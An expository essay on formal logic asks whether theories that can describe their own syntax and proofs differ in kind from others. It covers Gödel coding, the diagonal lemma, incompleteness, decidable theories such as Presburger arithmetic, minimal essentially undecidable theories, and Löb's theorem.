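# Do formal systems that can model themselves differ in kind from systems that only describe the external world?

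## What it means for a formal system to describe itself

A formal system, or theory, consists of a language, a computable list of axioms and fixed rules of proof. Mathematicians usually build one to describe a particular subject, such as points and lines, sets or the whole numbers. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that a theory of the whole numbers can also state and prove facts about its own formulas and proofs, because numbers can encode them. Other theories, including a standard axiomatisation of Euclidean geometry, cannot do this. Whether the two sorts of theory differ in kind depends on what "self-description" means, because the term covers several abilities and a theory can have some without the others.

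### Proof and truth

The language of a theory fixes which strings of symbols count as formulas. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last formula in a proof is a theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that an algorithm can decide whether a formula is an axiom, whether a step obeys a rule, and therefore whether a sequence is a proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either that statement or its negation. An inconsistent theory is trivially complete because it proves every statement.

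A set is decidable when an algorithm can determine whether any given item belongs to it. A set is listable when an algorithm can print its members one after another, with no guarantee of when a given member will appear. The theorems of any theory are listable, because an algorithm can go through all finite sequences of formulas, check whether each is a proof, and print the last line of each one that is. Every theorem eventually appears on this list, but someone waiting for a formula that is not a theorem may wait forever. If the theory is both consistent and complete, either the formula or its negation eventually appears, which settles whether the formula is a theorem, so the theory is decidable.

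Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete and decidable. Alfred Tarski later proved the same of the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, and of Euclidean geometry.

Whole-number arithmetic with both addition and multiplication behaves differently. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has a handful of axioms about zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, such as that x + 0 = x and that zero is not one more than any number. Peano arithmetic, or PA, adds induction: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, states that every consistent theory that contains Q and has a computable list of axioms leaves some sentence of its language neither provable nor refutable.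 Adding axioms still leaves some sentence unsettled, as long as the list stays computable and consistent.

That result distinguishes what is true of the numbers from what a theory proves. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck 2022) defines truth by the standard interpretation of the language, on which the variables range over the natural numbers, "+" means addition, and so on. Every sentence of arithmetic is either true or false on that interpretation, so the set of true ones, called True Arithmetic, is complete. But no algorithm can generate axioms for it, so it is not a formal system in the sense used here. Any formal system of true axioms containing Q leaves some arithmetical truth unproved, though another system can prove that truth by adding it as an axiom.

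Axioms also do not fully determine which objects they describe. A model of a theory is any structure in which all its axioms hold. Arithmetic has models that contain not only the standard numbers, which can be reached from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times, but also further elements called non-standard numbers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* gives the usual argument, which starts with every truth of arithmetic and adds a new name c, along with the sentences "0 < c", "1 < c", "2 < c" and so on. Any finite part of this list holds of the standard numbers if c names a large enough one. By the compactness theorem, a list of sentences has a model if each finite part of it does, so the whole list has a model in which c is larger than every standard number. Even all the truths of arithmetic together therefore do not single out the standard numbers. The dialogue *Standard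 and Nonstandard Numbers* applies this to a computer program. If the program stops at step 97, PA proves that it stops, because every model contains 97. If it never stops, there may still be a model in which it "stops" at a non-standard step, and in that case PA cannot prove that it runs forever.

### Turning formulas into numbers

Coding is what lets a theory of numbers speak about formulas. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* starts by giving each symbol a number. Four of them are enough for an example:

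| Symbol | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero | 1 |
| ′ | plus one | 2 |
| + | addition | 3 |
| = | equals | 5 |

The formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Raising successive primes to the entries of a sequence and multiplying the results turns it into a single number, so the code of "0 = 0" is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Because every whole number above 1 splits into primes in exactly one way, the sequence can be recovered from the number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and hence the string 0′, the system's name for the number one.

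The claim that a string is a formula is easiest to translate for the simplest formulas, which are equations between two numerals, such as 0′ = 0″. A numeral is a 0 followed by some number of strokes, possibly none. A number codes such an equation exactly when its prime factors are the first few primes with no gaps and their powers follow a fixed pattern: the first power is 1, exactly one power is 5, the power right after the 5 is 1, and all the others are 2. The number 2430 passes this test. The number 18 fails because none of its powers is 5, and the string it codes, 0′, is a name rather than a formula. The number 119,070, which is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ × 7², also passes. It codes 0 = 0′, which is false but well formed. The test uses only division by primes, so "this string is an equation" has become a statement about numbers.

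The same method covers the whole of a theory's grammar and its proofs. Gödel's *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (1931) does this in 46 definitions. The first defines divisibility: x is divisible by y if there is a z no larger than x with x = y × z. The limit on z means that a finite number of multiplications can settle the question. The first 45 definitions all limit their searches in this way, and they lead up to the relation "x codes a proof of the formula with code y". The last defines provability as "there is some x that codes a proof of y". It puts no limit on x, because nothing fixes in advance how long a proof may be. We can therefore always decide whether x codes a proof of y, but we can only list the provable formulas. The formula that expresses provability is called the theory's provability predicate.

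The coding does not have to use primes. Any scheme works if a machine can convert strings to numbers and back. Heck reads symbols as the digits of a base-16 number, so the string ")+0∃∨" becomes 187,189, and the same string in brackets becomes 16⁶ + 16 × 187,189 + 2. R. B. Braithwaite, who introduced the English translation of Gödel's paper, compared Gödel's numbering to Descartes' coordinates. Gödel proved theorems about strings of symbols by proving theorems about numbers, much as Descartes proved theorems about points by proving theorems about pairs of numbers.

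### Four abilities

Talk of systems that model themselves also occurs in research on artificial agents. For Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, an agent's stock of sentences is a model of its environment, because each sentence represents how things stand there, for instance that one block lies on another. The agent is introspective if it can also model itself and its own reasoning. His examples of introspective beliefs include having no knowledge about a striped block and believing that some of one's beliefs are false. These are quite different achievements. One concerns what the agent knows about a single object, and the other is a verdict on everything it believes. In formal theories the differences can be made exact, and "modelling itself" may mean any of four things:

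1. stating claims about its own formulas;
2. settling single claims of that sort by calculation;
3. proving general laws about its own proofs;
4. endorsing its own proofs as consistent or true.

What a formal system can state depends only on its language. A formula defines a set of numbers if it is true of exactly the members of that set, whether or not any theory proves this. The language of arithmetic can define the set of codes of sentences that PA does not prove, but no consistent formal system has theorems that pick out exactly this set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A theory may therefore be able to express a property of its own formulas without being able to prove exactly which formulas have it.

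Settling single claims requires surprisingly few axioms, and those of Q are enough. For every decidable property there is a formula that Q proves of each number that has the property and refutes of each number that lacks it. Q therefore proves that 2430 codes a formula and that 18 does not, and for any two given numbers it settles whether the first codes a proof of the second. For provability, Q is only guaranteed to settle the positive cases. If a sentence has a proof, that proof is coded by a particular number, a calculation confirms this, and Q proves that the sentence is provable. If the sentence has no proof, there may be no calculation that shows this.

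General laws are harder to prove, and Heck stresses the difference between proving each case and proving that every case holds. Q proves 0 ≠ 1, 1 ≠ 2, 2 ≠ 3 and so on for all the standard numbers, but it does not prove that no number equals its own successor. To show this, Heck adds Augustus Caesar to the natural numbers as an extra object and stipulates that Caesar is his own successor. With suitable rules for adding and multiplying Caesar, every axiom of Q still holds, but the general law fails. PA proves the law in two lines by induction.

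Laws about proofs follow the same pattern. One such law is that whenever A and "if A then B" are both provable, B is provable too. You can prove B by joining the two proofs end to end and writing B underneath, but the theory has to prove that this works for whatever numbers code the two proofs, which it can't do by going through examples. This law is one of the three derivability conditions used in the usual proof of Löb's theorem, a result about theories that reason about their own proofs. Another condition is that the theory must prove that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable. The remaining condition is only that whenever the theory proves A, it also proves "A is provable", which it can do by calculation. PA meets all three.

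Endorsement goes further still. A theory T would endorse itself by proving its consistency sentence, Con(T), which states that no number codes a proof in T of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. A stronger endorsement would add that whatever T proves is true. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent theory containing enough arithmetic proves its own consistency sentence. So if PA is consistent, it has a model in which Con(PA) is false. Pruss (2025), in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)*, describes the supposed proof of a contradiction in such a model. PA proves the consistency of every finite selection of its own axioms, so the list of axioms used in the supposed proof must have a non-standard code. At least one item on that list is itself a non-standard number, which codes no genuine axiom or even a genuine formula, because the formula would have to be infinitely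 long. Con(PA) is therefore false in the model, though true of the ordinary numbers, in large part because some items that meet the definition of "axiom of PA" in the model are not axioms of PA.

### What "in kind" could mean

The claim that self-describing theories differ in kind from the rest has at least three readings, and evidence for one need not support another.

The claim that self-modeling systems differ in kind may mean that an exactly defined property separates them from other theories. Having a multiplication sign also divides theories sharply, so the property must matter for some further reason. The usual candidate is that Q can be interpreted in the theory, meaning that a translation turns every theorem of Q into a theorem of the theory. Set theory has this property, although its language has no symbols for numbers, and it can code formulas directly as sets. There may also be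 more than one boundary. Q settles individual claims about proofs but lacks many of the general laws that PA proves, so requiring only such calculations will include some theories that requiring the general laws would exclude.

On another reading, a difference in kind means that some theorems hold only for theories on one side of the boundary. The distinguishing result is that a consistent theory that interprets Q has no complete, consistent extension with a computable list of axioms. This is not true of Presburger's theory of addition or Tarski's geometry, which are already complete. Incompleteness alone does not mark the difference, because removing an independent axiom from Tarski's geometry also leaves it incomplete, and restoring the axiom makes it complete again.

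On the most demanding reading, no amount of added facts about the outside world can give a system the ability to describe itself. Tarski's theory of the real numbers seems to support this. It settles every sentence in its language, so there is no further fact in that language to add, yet it cannot describe its own proofs. The theory of addition is evidence against it. If we add a multiplication sign to its language and two axioms, x × 0 = 0 and x × (y + 1) = (x × y) + x, the new theory contains Q, and so it can express claims about its own formulas and settle individual ones by calculation. Both axioms are ordinary facts about numbers, and neither mentions a formula or a proof.

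Arithmetic is a puzzling case because it is a theory of an outside subject, yet it can describe itself without having a word for "formula", "proof" or "this theory". Braithwaite distinguished the sentence that Gödel showed to be undecidable, which is a proposition about whole numbers, from the statement that it is undecidable, which belongs to the study of arithmetic from outside. Coding sets up an exact correspondence between the two, but this does not obviously make a statement about numbers a statement about formulas as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a simple theory of ancestors, which one can interpret in arithmetic without turning grandmothers into numbers. It is therefore fair to ask why coding should turn a statement about the number 2430 into a statement about the formula 0 = 0.

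## Theorems on which theories can describe their own syntax

A theory can use coding to prove facts about its own formulas only if it can carry out the necessary calculations. For this it needs a formula for each operation used in grammar and proof, such as replacing a variable with a numeral. Presburger's theory of addition and Tarski's theory of the real numbers lack such formulas, although they prove a great deal about numbers.

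### Two theories that settle everything they can express

Stansifer (1984), in *Presburger’s Article on Integer Arithmetic*, translates Presburger's axioms, which describe the integers, including negative ones, in a language with 0, 1, + and = but no multiplication sign. A few axioms state the ordinary rules of addition and that any two integers have a difference. The rest form infinite lists, each with one axiom for every whole number above 1. The axioms for 2 state that a + a = b + b only if a = b, that every integer has the form x + x or x + x + 1, and that a + a + 1 is never 0.

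Presburger proved completeness by eliminating quantifiers, the phrases "there is an x" and "for every x", one at a time. For example, the formula "there is an x such that x + x + 1 = y" holds exactly when y leaves remainder 1 on division by 2, and this second version no longer mentions x. Stansifer concedes that adding a new expression for remainders looks like cheating, but it does no harm because remainders are easy to compute. Chistikov (2026), in *Three views on Presburger arithmetic*, gives the full sentence "for every x there are y and z such that x = 2y or x = 2z + 1" as an example. Eliminating y and z leaves the claim that every x has remainder 0 or 1 on division by 2, and there are only two remainders to check. Every sentence reduces in this way to claims about particular integers, such as 1 + 1 = 0, which can be proved or disproved from the axioms. The theory is therefore complete,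 and the procedure is an algorithm that decides its theorems.

Elimination also shows what cannot be defined using addition alone. A formula about a single number x reduces to a combination of claims about how x compares with certain fixed numbers and what remainders it leaves when divided by others. From some point on, the numbers that satisfy the formula must therefore recur at regular intervals, as the even numbers do. The gaps between the squares (0, 1, 4, 9, 16, ...) keep growing, so no formula defines the squares. A formula for multiplication would also give one for the squares, so the theory cannot define multiplication either. Nor can it define the powers of 2, on which the prime coding of formulas relies, because the gaps between them also keep growing.

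Having multiplication is not enough for a theory to describe its own syntax. Tarski's theory of the real numbers has multiplication and is still complete and decidable, again by quantifier elimination. For example, "there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which has no quantifier. Tarski showed how to find a quantifier-free equivalent for every formula in the language.

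A formula about a single real number reduces to polynomial equations and inequalities. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots and keeps the same sign between consecutive roots, so the formula picks out finitely many points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no formula picks out exactly those numbers. Individual whole numbers can still be written in the theory, with 2 as 1 + 1, and it proves that 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6. But its language cannot express "for some whole number", which is needed to say that a statement is provable, meaning that some whole number codes a proof of it.

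The size of a number system is a poor guide to whether its theory can describe its own syntax. Cheng (2020) notes in *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* that a formula can pick out the whole numbers within the integers and within the fractions. Among the integers, for instance, they are exactly the sums of four squares. The full theories of both systems, with addition and multiplication, are undecidable, but the theory of the real numbers, which include all the integers and fractions, is decidable.

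### The diagonal lemma

Any theory F that contains Q has formulas that represent the computable operations on codes. This is enough to prove the diagonal lemma: for any formula A(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if A(⌜D⌝)", where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code.

An English sentence due to the philosopher W. V. Quine gives the idea. Take the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation", and write it once in quotation marks and then again without them. The result is a sentence that attributes falsehood to the very sentence one gets by following its instructions, which is itself. Serény, in *Gödel, Tarski, Church, and the Liar*, points out that this trick depends on English word order and that substitution for a variable does the same job in any language. The formal proof also turns on substitution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia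 of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* explains. It has five steps:

1. Define a function d on codes. If n codes a formula B(x), then d(n) is the code of B(n), the sentence that results from putting the numeral for n in place of x. A machine can compute d by decoding n, making the replacement and coding the result.
2. Since F contains Q, it has a formula S(x, y) for this function. For each particular n, F proves that d(n) is the one and only y for which S(n, y) holds.
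3. Let B(x) be the formula "there is a y such that S(x, y) and A(y)". Informally, it states that d(x) has property A. This formula has a code, b.
4. Let D be the sentence B(b). It comes from putting the numeral for b into the formula whose code is b, so by the definition of d its code is d(b).
5. Written out, D is "there is a y such that S(b, y) and A(y)". By step 2, F proves that the only candidate for y is d(b). It therefore proves that D holds if and only if A holds of d(b), which is D's own code.

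The lemma is not paradoxical in itself, and it causes problems only for particular choices of A. If A(x) is "x is even", then D is equivalent to the claim that D's code is even, and F proves or refutes it by a calculation. The lemma supplies only an equivalence, and whether that makes D a sentence about itself is disputed.

### Incompleteness and the undefinability of truth

Gödel's first theorem follows from applying the lemma to "x is not provable in F". Let Prov(x) be F's provability predicate. The lemma gives a sentence G such that F proves "G if and only if not Prov(⌜G⌝)".

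Suppose F proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and F can verify this by calculation, so F proves Prov(⌜G⌝). F then also proves "not G" by the equivalence, which makes F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.

Now suppose F proves "not G". By the equivalence, F also proves that some number codes a proof of G. If F is consistent, no number does, and F proves this separately for 0, 1, 2 and so on. These theorems don't produce a contradiction within F, so Gödel needed an assumption stronger than consistency to rule out this case.

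Rosser removed that assumption by changing the predicate. A sentence is Rosser-provable if some number codes a proof of it and no smaller number codes a proof of its negation. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence H that is equivalent in F to "H is not Rosser-provable". Suppose F is consistent. If F proves H by a proof with code n, then no number below n codes a proof of "not H". F can prove this because there are only finitely many numbers to check, so it also proves that H is Rosser-provable, and hence proves "not H". If F instead proves "not H" by a proof with code m, then no number up to m codes a proof of H, and F can prove this in the same way. Any proof of H would therefore have a code larger than m, which codes a proof of "not H". So F proves that H is not Rosser-provable, and hence proves H. Both cases contradict F's consistency.

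The same device shows that no algorithm decides which sentences are theorems of F. If one did, F would have a formula T(x) such that F proves T(⌜S⌝) when S is a theorem and refutes it when S is not. Take a sentence E that F proves equivalent to "not T(⌜E⌝)". If E is a theorem, F proves T(⌜E⌝) and so refutes E. If E is not a theorem, F refutes T(⌜E⌝) and so proves E.

These arguments apply to every consistent extension of F with a computable list of axioms. F is therefore essentially undecidable, which means that no consistent extension in the same language has an algorithm deciding its theorems. This is equivalent to saying that every consistent extension with a computable list of axioms is incomplete (Cheng 2019, *Finding the Limit of Incompleteness I*).

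By Tarski's theorem, no formula in the language of arithmetic holds of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. Suppose there were such a formula, True(x). The diagonal lemma would give a sentence L that is true if and only if True(⌜L⌝) is false, so L would be true if and only if it was not true. Provability in a formal system, by contrast, can be defined by a formula in the language of arithmetic. The true sentences and the system's theorems must therefore be different sets, so a system that proves only truths must leave some truths unproved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first arrived at incompleteness by noticing that truth is undefinable.

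True Arithmetic, the set of all true sentences about the whole numbers, is complete. Gödel's incompleteness theorem does not apply to it because no algorithm can list axioms for it. It contains Q, so the diagonal lemma holds in it. It settles every question about which strings are formulas and which sequences are proofs in PA. If PA is consistent, True Arithmetic also contains Con(PA). A theory that describes its own grammar can therefore be complete if it has no computable list of axioms.

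True Arithmetic can describe the proofs of any formal system, but it cannot define its own theorems. These are the true sentences of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no formula in its language defines them.

Presburger arithmetic can have the opposite combination, a formula for provability but none for substitution. An algorithm can decide which sentences the theory proves, so we can give those sentences even codes and all others odd codes, and a machine can still convert sentences to codes and back. Under this coding, "x is even" defines provability, and the theory correctly settles whether each of its own sentences is provable. No coding gives it formulas for both provability and substitution, because the proof of the diagonal lemma would then work and some sentence would be equivalent to its own unprovability. Since Presburger arithmetic is complete, it would have to prove or refute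 that sentence, and either would lead to a contradiction.

| Theory | Computable list of axioms | Formula for every decidable property | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of integers (Presburger) | yes | no | yes |
| Real numbers (Tarski) | yes | no | yes |
| Q and PA | yes | yes | no |
| True Arithmetic | no | yes | yes |

No consistent theory can have all three properties. Theories weaker than Q show that permanent incompleteness does not begin at the point where a formal system can describe its own syntax, though the table might suggest that it does.

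### How little arithmetic is enough

Q has seven axioms:

- Different numbers have different successors, where the successor of a number is that number plus one.
- Zero is not the successor of any number.
- Every number other than zero is the successor of some number.
- Adding zero to x gives x.
- Adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y.
- Multiplying x by zero gives zero.
- Multiplying x by the successor of y gives x × y + x.

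In *Undecidable Theories* (1953), Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson also introduced a weaker theory, R. Its axioms include every correct sum of particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, and every correct product, and they state that different numerals stand for different numbers. For each number n there are two axioms about order: anything less than or equal to n is one of 0, 1, …, n, and everything is either at most n or at least n. Rosser's argument relies on just these facts about order, since it requires checking all the numbers up to m in F and proving in F that everything else is greater than m.

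R is strictly weaker than Q, in the sense that Q interprets R but R does not interpret Q. Cheng explains that because Q has only seven axioms, an interpretation of Q in R would use only finitely many of R's axioms. Any finite set of R's axioms holds in some finite structure, for example one in which counting stops at a large number and stays there. The interpretation would then yield a finite model of Q, which is impossible because Q has only infinite models.

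A reduced version of R keeps only the axioms that give the products of numerals, those that make different numerals distinct, and those stating that the numbers less than or equal to n are exactly 0, 1, …, n. It is as strong as R, but removing any one of these groups leaves a theory with a complete, decidable extension. Without the product axioms, we can read "×" as another sign for addition and obtain Presburger's theory. Without the distinctness axioms, a structure containing a single number satisfies the rest. Without the order axioms, the theory of the real numbers is such an extension. The reals obey every multiplication fact about whole numbers, but they include infinitely many others between 0 and 1, so a search through the numbers up to n would never end.

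Removing any of Q's seven axioms leaves a theory with a complete and decidable extension. Pakhomov, Murwanashyaka and Visser (2022) explain in *There Are No Minimal Essentially Undecidable Theories* that this is little evidence that Q is the exact boundary, because it depends on how we write the axioms. If we join all seven with "and", Q has a single axiom, and removing it leaves pure logic. Any essentially undecidable theory with finitely many axioms is minimal in that sense. Some weaker versions of Q are also essentially undecidable. One applies the axioms for addition and multiplication only to numbers that differ from their own successors, which exempts objects like Heck's Augustus Caesar. Comparing theories by interpretation is fairer because it depends only on what they prove.

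### No weakest theory

Pakhomov and colleagues proved that for every essentially undecidable theory with a computable list of axioms, there is another such theory that is strictly weaker under interpretation. No theory therefore marks the boundary on that comparison.

They first show that a minimal essentially undecidable theory would have to be no stronger than any other. Given two essentially undecidable theories U and V, they build a third that both can interpret. It has a new sentence P and includes each axiom of U with the condition "if P" and each axiom of V with the condition "if not P". U interprets it by treating P as true, and V does so by treating P as false. The combined theory is still essentially undecidable. A consistent, decidable extension of it would be compatible with either P or "not P", and adding whichever one fits would give a consistent, decidable theory that interprets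 U or V, which is impossible. If U were minimal, it could not be stronger than the combined theory, so the combined theory would interpret U, and V would too. To rule out a minimal theory, it is therefore enough to show that no essentially undecidable theory can be interpreted by all the others.

The proof is short for theories with finitely many axioms. Given any computer program that needs no input, we start with ten axioms about zero, successor, order, addition and multiplication. These axioms hold for the whole numbers and also for any finite stretch 0, 1, …, n on which counting stops at n. We then add an axiom stating that the program stops after some number of steps within the structure.

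If the program stops, a long enough finite stretch satisfies all these axioms. A theory with a finite model cannot interpret an essentially undecidable theory, because an algorithm can settle every question about a finite structure. If the program never stops, no finite stretch satisfies the axioms, and the theory proves all the axioms of R, so it is either essentially undecidable or inconsistent.

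Suppose there were a weakest essentially undecidable theory with finitely many axioms. The theory built from a program would interpret it exactly when the program never stops, since an inconsistent theory interprets everything. An algorithm could find each such interpretation by trying one translation after another and searching for proofs of the translated axioms, so it could list all the programs that never stop. Running programs lists all those that do. Together, the two lists would decide whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

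### A theory about boxes

The proof for theories with infinitely many axioms starts from J, a slightly modified version of a 1953 theory of Janiczak's. We can picture J as describing objects sorted into boxes, a subject that has nothing to do with formulas or even numbers. Its only relation, apart from equality, is "x is in the same box as y". Its axioms are that this is an equivalence relation, that there is at most one box of each finite size, and that for each n there are at least n boxes with n or more objects.

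Let A₀ be the sentence "some box holds exactly one object", A₁ the sentence "some box holds exactly two objects", and so on. J neither proves nor refutes any of these sentences, and settling some of them does not settle any of the others. Quantifier elimination shows that every sentence in the language is equivalent in J to a Boolean combination of finitely many of them. J is therefore decidable, and it remains so if we add finitely many of these sentences or their negations as axioms.

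Adding infinitely many can change this. Two listable sets of numbers with no common member are inseparable when no decidable set contains all of one and none of the other. For example, the programs that output 0 when run on their own code (the 0 group) are inseparable from those that output 1 (the 1 group). If a decidable set contained all of the 0 group and none of the 1 group, we could write a program that outputs 1 for every code in the decidable set and 0 for every other code. When run on its own code, this program would output 1 if the decidable set contains that code and 0 if not. Either result contradicts the separation.

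Let Y and Z be an inseparable pair, and let W be the theory J plus the sentence Aₙ for every n in Y and the negation of Aₙ for every n in Z. If W had a consistent, decidable extension, the numbers n for which that extension proves Aₙ would form a decidable set containing all of Y and none of Z. No such set exists, because Y and Z are inseparable, so W is essentially undecidable.

Pakhomov and colleagues then choose Y and Z so that W does not interpret a given essentially undecidable theory U, such as R. They go through all translations of U's language into the language of boxes. J with finitely many decisions about the sentences Aₙ is decidable, so no translation can turn every theorem of U into a theorem of that theory. For each translation, an algorithm can therefore find theorems of U whose translations fail, and those translations depend on only finitely many of the Aₙ. The construction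 leaves a long enough gap in the numbers available to Y and Z that W's axioms do not decide the relevant Aₙ, so W cannot prove all the translated theorems either. It does this for every translation, so none interprets U in W.

When U is R, the resulting W is strictly weaker than R. R interprets W because, by a theorem of Visser's that Cheng reports, R interprets every theory that has a computable list of axioms and whose finite parts all have finite models. Every finite part of W has a finite model because it requires only that boxes of some sizes exist and boxes of certain other sizes do not.

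W's language is also unsuited to coding. A formula about two objects reduces to claims about whether they are equal, whether they share a box, and how large their boxes are up to some fixed limit. Among infinitely many objects, two must have boxes that are either the same size or both larger than the limit. If the formula holds of those two in one order, it also holds in the other. So if we used objects as codes, no formula could express even that one code is smaller than another.

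A theory can therefore be incurably incomplete without the arithmetic that theories use to describe themselves. Diagonal reasoning is still involved, since the example of an inseparable pair depends on running a program on its own code. But that reasoning is part of the mathematics used to choose W's axioms, and W cannot express it.

Some essentially undecidable theories with finitely many axioms also fail to interpret R. They are less open than W to the objection that the theory is artificial because its infinite list of axioms has the computation built in. William Hanf proved in 1965 that essentially undecidable theories with finitely many axioms occur at every level of undecidability that a listable set can have, including levels at which deciding the theorems is strictly easier than deciding those of PA. No consistent theory with a computable list of axioms that interprets R is easier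 than PA in this way, so Hanf's easier examples do not interpret R. They are not weaker than R, however, because R cannot interpret any essentially undecidable theory with finitely many axioms, for much the same reason that it cannot interpret Q.

Some theories below R can also calculate facts about their own syntax. Cheng describes a theory due to Emil Jeřábek that has a name for every number and a symbol for every computable function. Its axioms state only that different numbers are different and that each function has its correct values. The diagonal lemma is especially easy to prove in it because the language has a symbol for the function d. The theory can verify any particular proof by calculation, but Jeřábek showed that it does not interpret R. Permanent incompleteness, calculation about syntax, and the arithmetic of R are therefore distinct properties.

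Essential undecidability is exactly defined, and every consistent theory either has it or lacks it. The boundary is therefore sharp even though there is no weakest essentially undecidable theory, just as the difference between positive fractions and zero is sharp even though there is no smallest positive fraction. The theorem rules out a weakest set of axioms that could serve as the source of incompleteness.

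There is also some evidence that theories strong enough to interpret R form a natural group. Marian Pour-El and Saul Kripke proved in 1967 that for any two such theories with computable lists of axioms, an algorithm can match the sentences of one with those of the other, treating provably equivalent sentences as the same, in a way that preserves "and", "or", "not" and provability. R and PA are alike in this respect, although PA proves far more about numbers. J's sentences can also be matched with PA's in this way, but not by an algorithm, because J is decidable and PA is not.

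Stricter properties do not produce a weakest theory either. A theory is effectively inseparable if a program can find a counterexample to any proposed method of separating its provable sentences from its refutable ones. Such a program can also find an undecided sentence in any consistent extension with a computable list of axioms. *There are no minimal effectively inseparable theories* (2022) proves that for every theory with this property, there is a weaker one that also has it. *Essential Hereditary Undecidability* (2022) proves the same for theories so strong that every theory in their language consistent with them is undecidable.

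### A threshold of self-reference

These results conflict with a recent attempt to put the boundary at self-reference. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) argues that a system crosses a threshold when it can encode its own elements and formulate propositions about what it can derive. On this account, only a system above the threshold can express the question of its own limits, and the power that lets it do so also prevents it from deriving an answer.

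This is partly right, because Gödel's sentence G exists only in a theory that has formulas for substitution and provability. If "limit" means the inability to prove a sentence like G, limits begin with self-reference almost by definition. But limits begin in weaker theories if the word means incompleteness that no further axioms can remove, since W has this incompleteness even though it cannot encode its own formulas in the usual way.

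Presburger arithmetic proves every correct sum and settles every sentence in its language. It is a counterexample to Buono's further claim that a system unable to encode arithmetic cannot do basic counting and is worse off than one with Gödel's limitation. In 1954 Martin Davis programmed its decision procedure on a computer with only 1,024 words of memory. Stansifer describes this as probably the earliest theorem-proving program.

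Another of Buono's theorems drops the threshold of expressive power and extends the limit to every finite system. The proof assumes that a system representing itself would need an infinite hierarchy of levels, which a finite system cannot contain. Coding makes such a hierarchy unnecessary. For example, Q has seven axioms, and a single formula in its language represents the relation between its proofs and the sentences they prove.

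## Theorems on systems that reason about their own proofs

Q can check any particular proof in its own language. Proving general laws about all its proofs is harder, and logicians usually test for this ability with three derivability conditions, which are the premises of Löb's theorem. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem.

### The derivability conditions

Let T be a theory that contains Q, and let □A be the sentence "A is provable in T". The arrow → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and ⊥ is a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. The consistency sentence Con(T) is then ¬□⊥. The conditions are:

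- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If an implication and its first half are provable, so is its second half.
- D3: T proves □A → □□A. If A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable.

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays established D1 and D2, and Martin Löb introduced D3 in 1955, according to *A note on derivability conditions* (2019).

D1 needs only calculation, because □A has the form "there is a number x such that …", where a machine can check whether any given x qualifies. Logicians call such sentences Σ₁ ("sigma-one"). Q proves every true Σ₁ sentence by checking a number that makes it true. This property is called Σ₁-completeness.

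D3 requires T to prove that such calculations always succeed. As *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) explains, one can establish D3 by carrying out the proof of Σ₁-completeness inside T, which takes a lot of work even in PA. That proof uses induction, for example to show that T gets every sum right. Q has no induction, and as Oberhoff (2024) points out in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, Q cannot even prove that x + y = y + x.

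If Q proves A, then it also proves □□A by calculation, and □A → □□A follows. The case where Q does not prove A is harder, because Q would have to show that anything meeting its definition of a proof of A, including a non-standard number, yields a proof of □A.

Elementary arithmetic (EA) satisfies all three conditions. It adds to Q an axiom stating that 2ˣ exists for every x, along with induction for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. EA is stronger than Gödel's argument requires. In *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, Visser (2026) prefers to start from S¹₂, a weaker theory that Sam Buss designed to match computations that finish in a polynomial number of steps. Gödel's reasoning can be carried out in S¹₂ quite naturally.

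### Löb's theorem

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Such a sentence could seemingly be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Georg Kreisel replied that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. Löb then showed that Henkin's sentence is provable whenever the formula satisfies D1, D2 and D3. His theorem states that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

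Suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of the following lines, where ↔ means "if and only if":

1. K ↔ (□K → P). The diagonal lemma supplies such a K for the formula "if x is provable, then P".
2. □(K → (□K → P)). This is D1 applied to one half of line 1.
3. □K → □(□K → P). This follows from line 2 by D2.
4. □K → (□□K → □P). Applying D2 again breaks up the second box in line 3.
5. □K → □□K. This is D3.
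6. □K → □P. This combines lines 4 and 5.
7. □K → P. This combines line 6 with the assumption □P → P.
8. K. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. □K. This is D1 applied to line 8.
10. P. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

Henkin's sentence H satisfies H ↔ □H, so T proves □H → H and therefore H.

To get the second incompleteness theorem, let P be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, or Con(T). If T proves Con(T), it therefore proves ⊥. So a consistent theory that satisfies the three conditions does not prove its own consistency, though some theories built to avoid the conditions do prove theirs.

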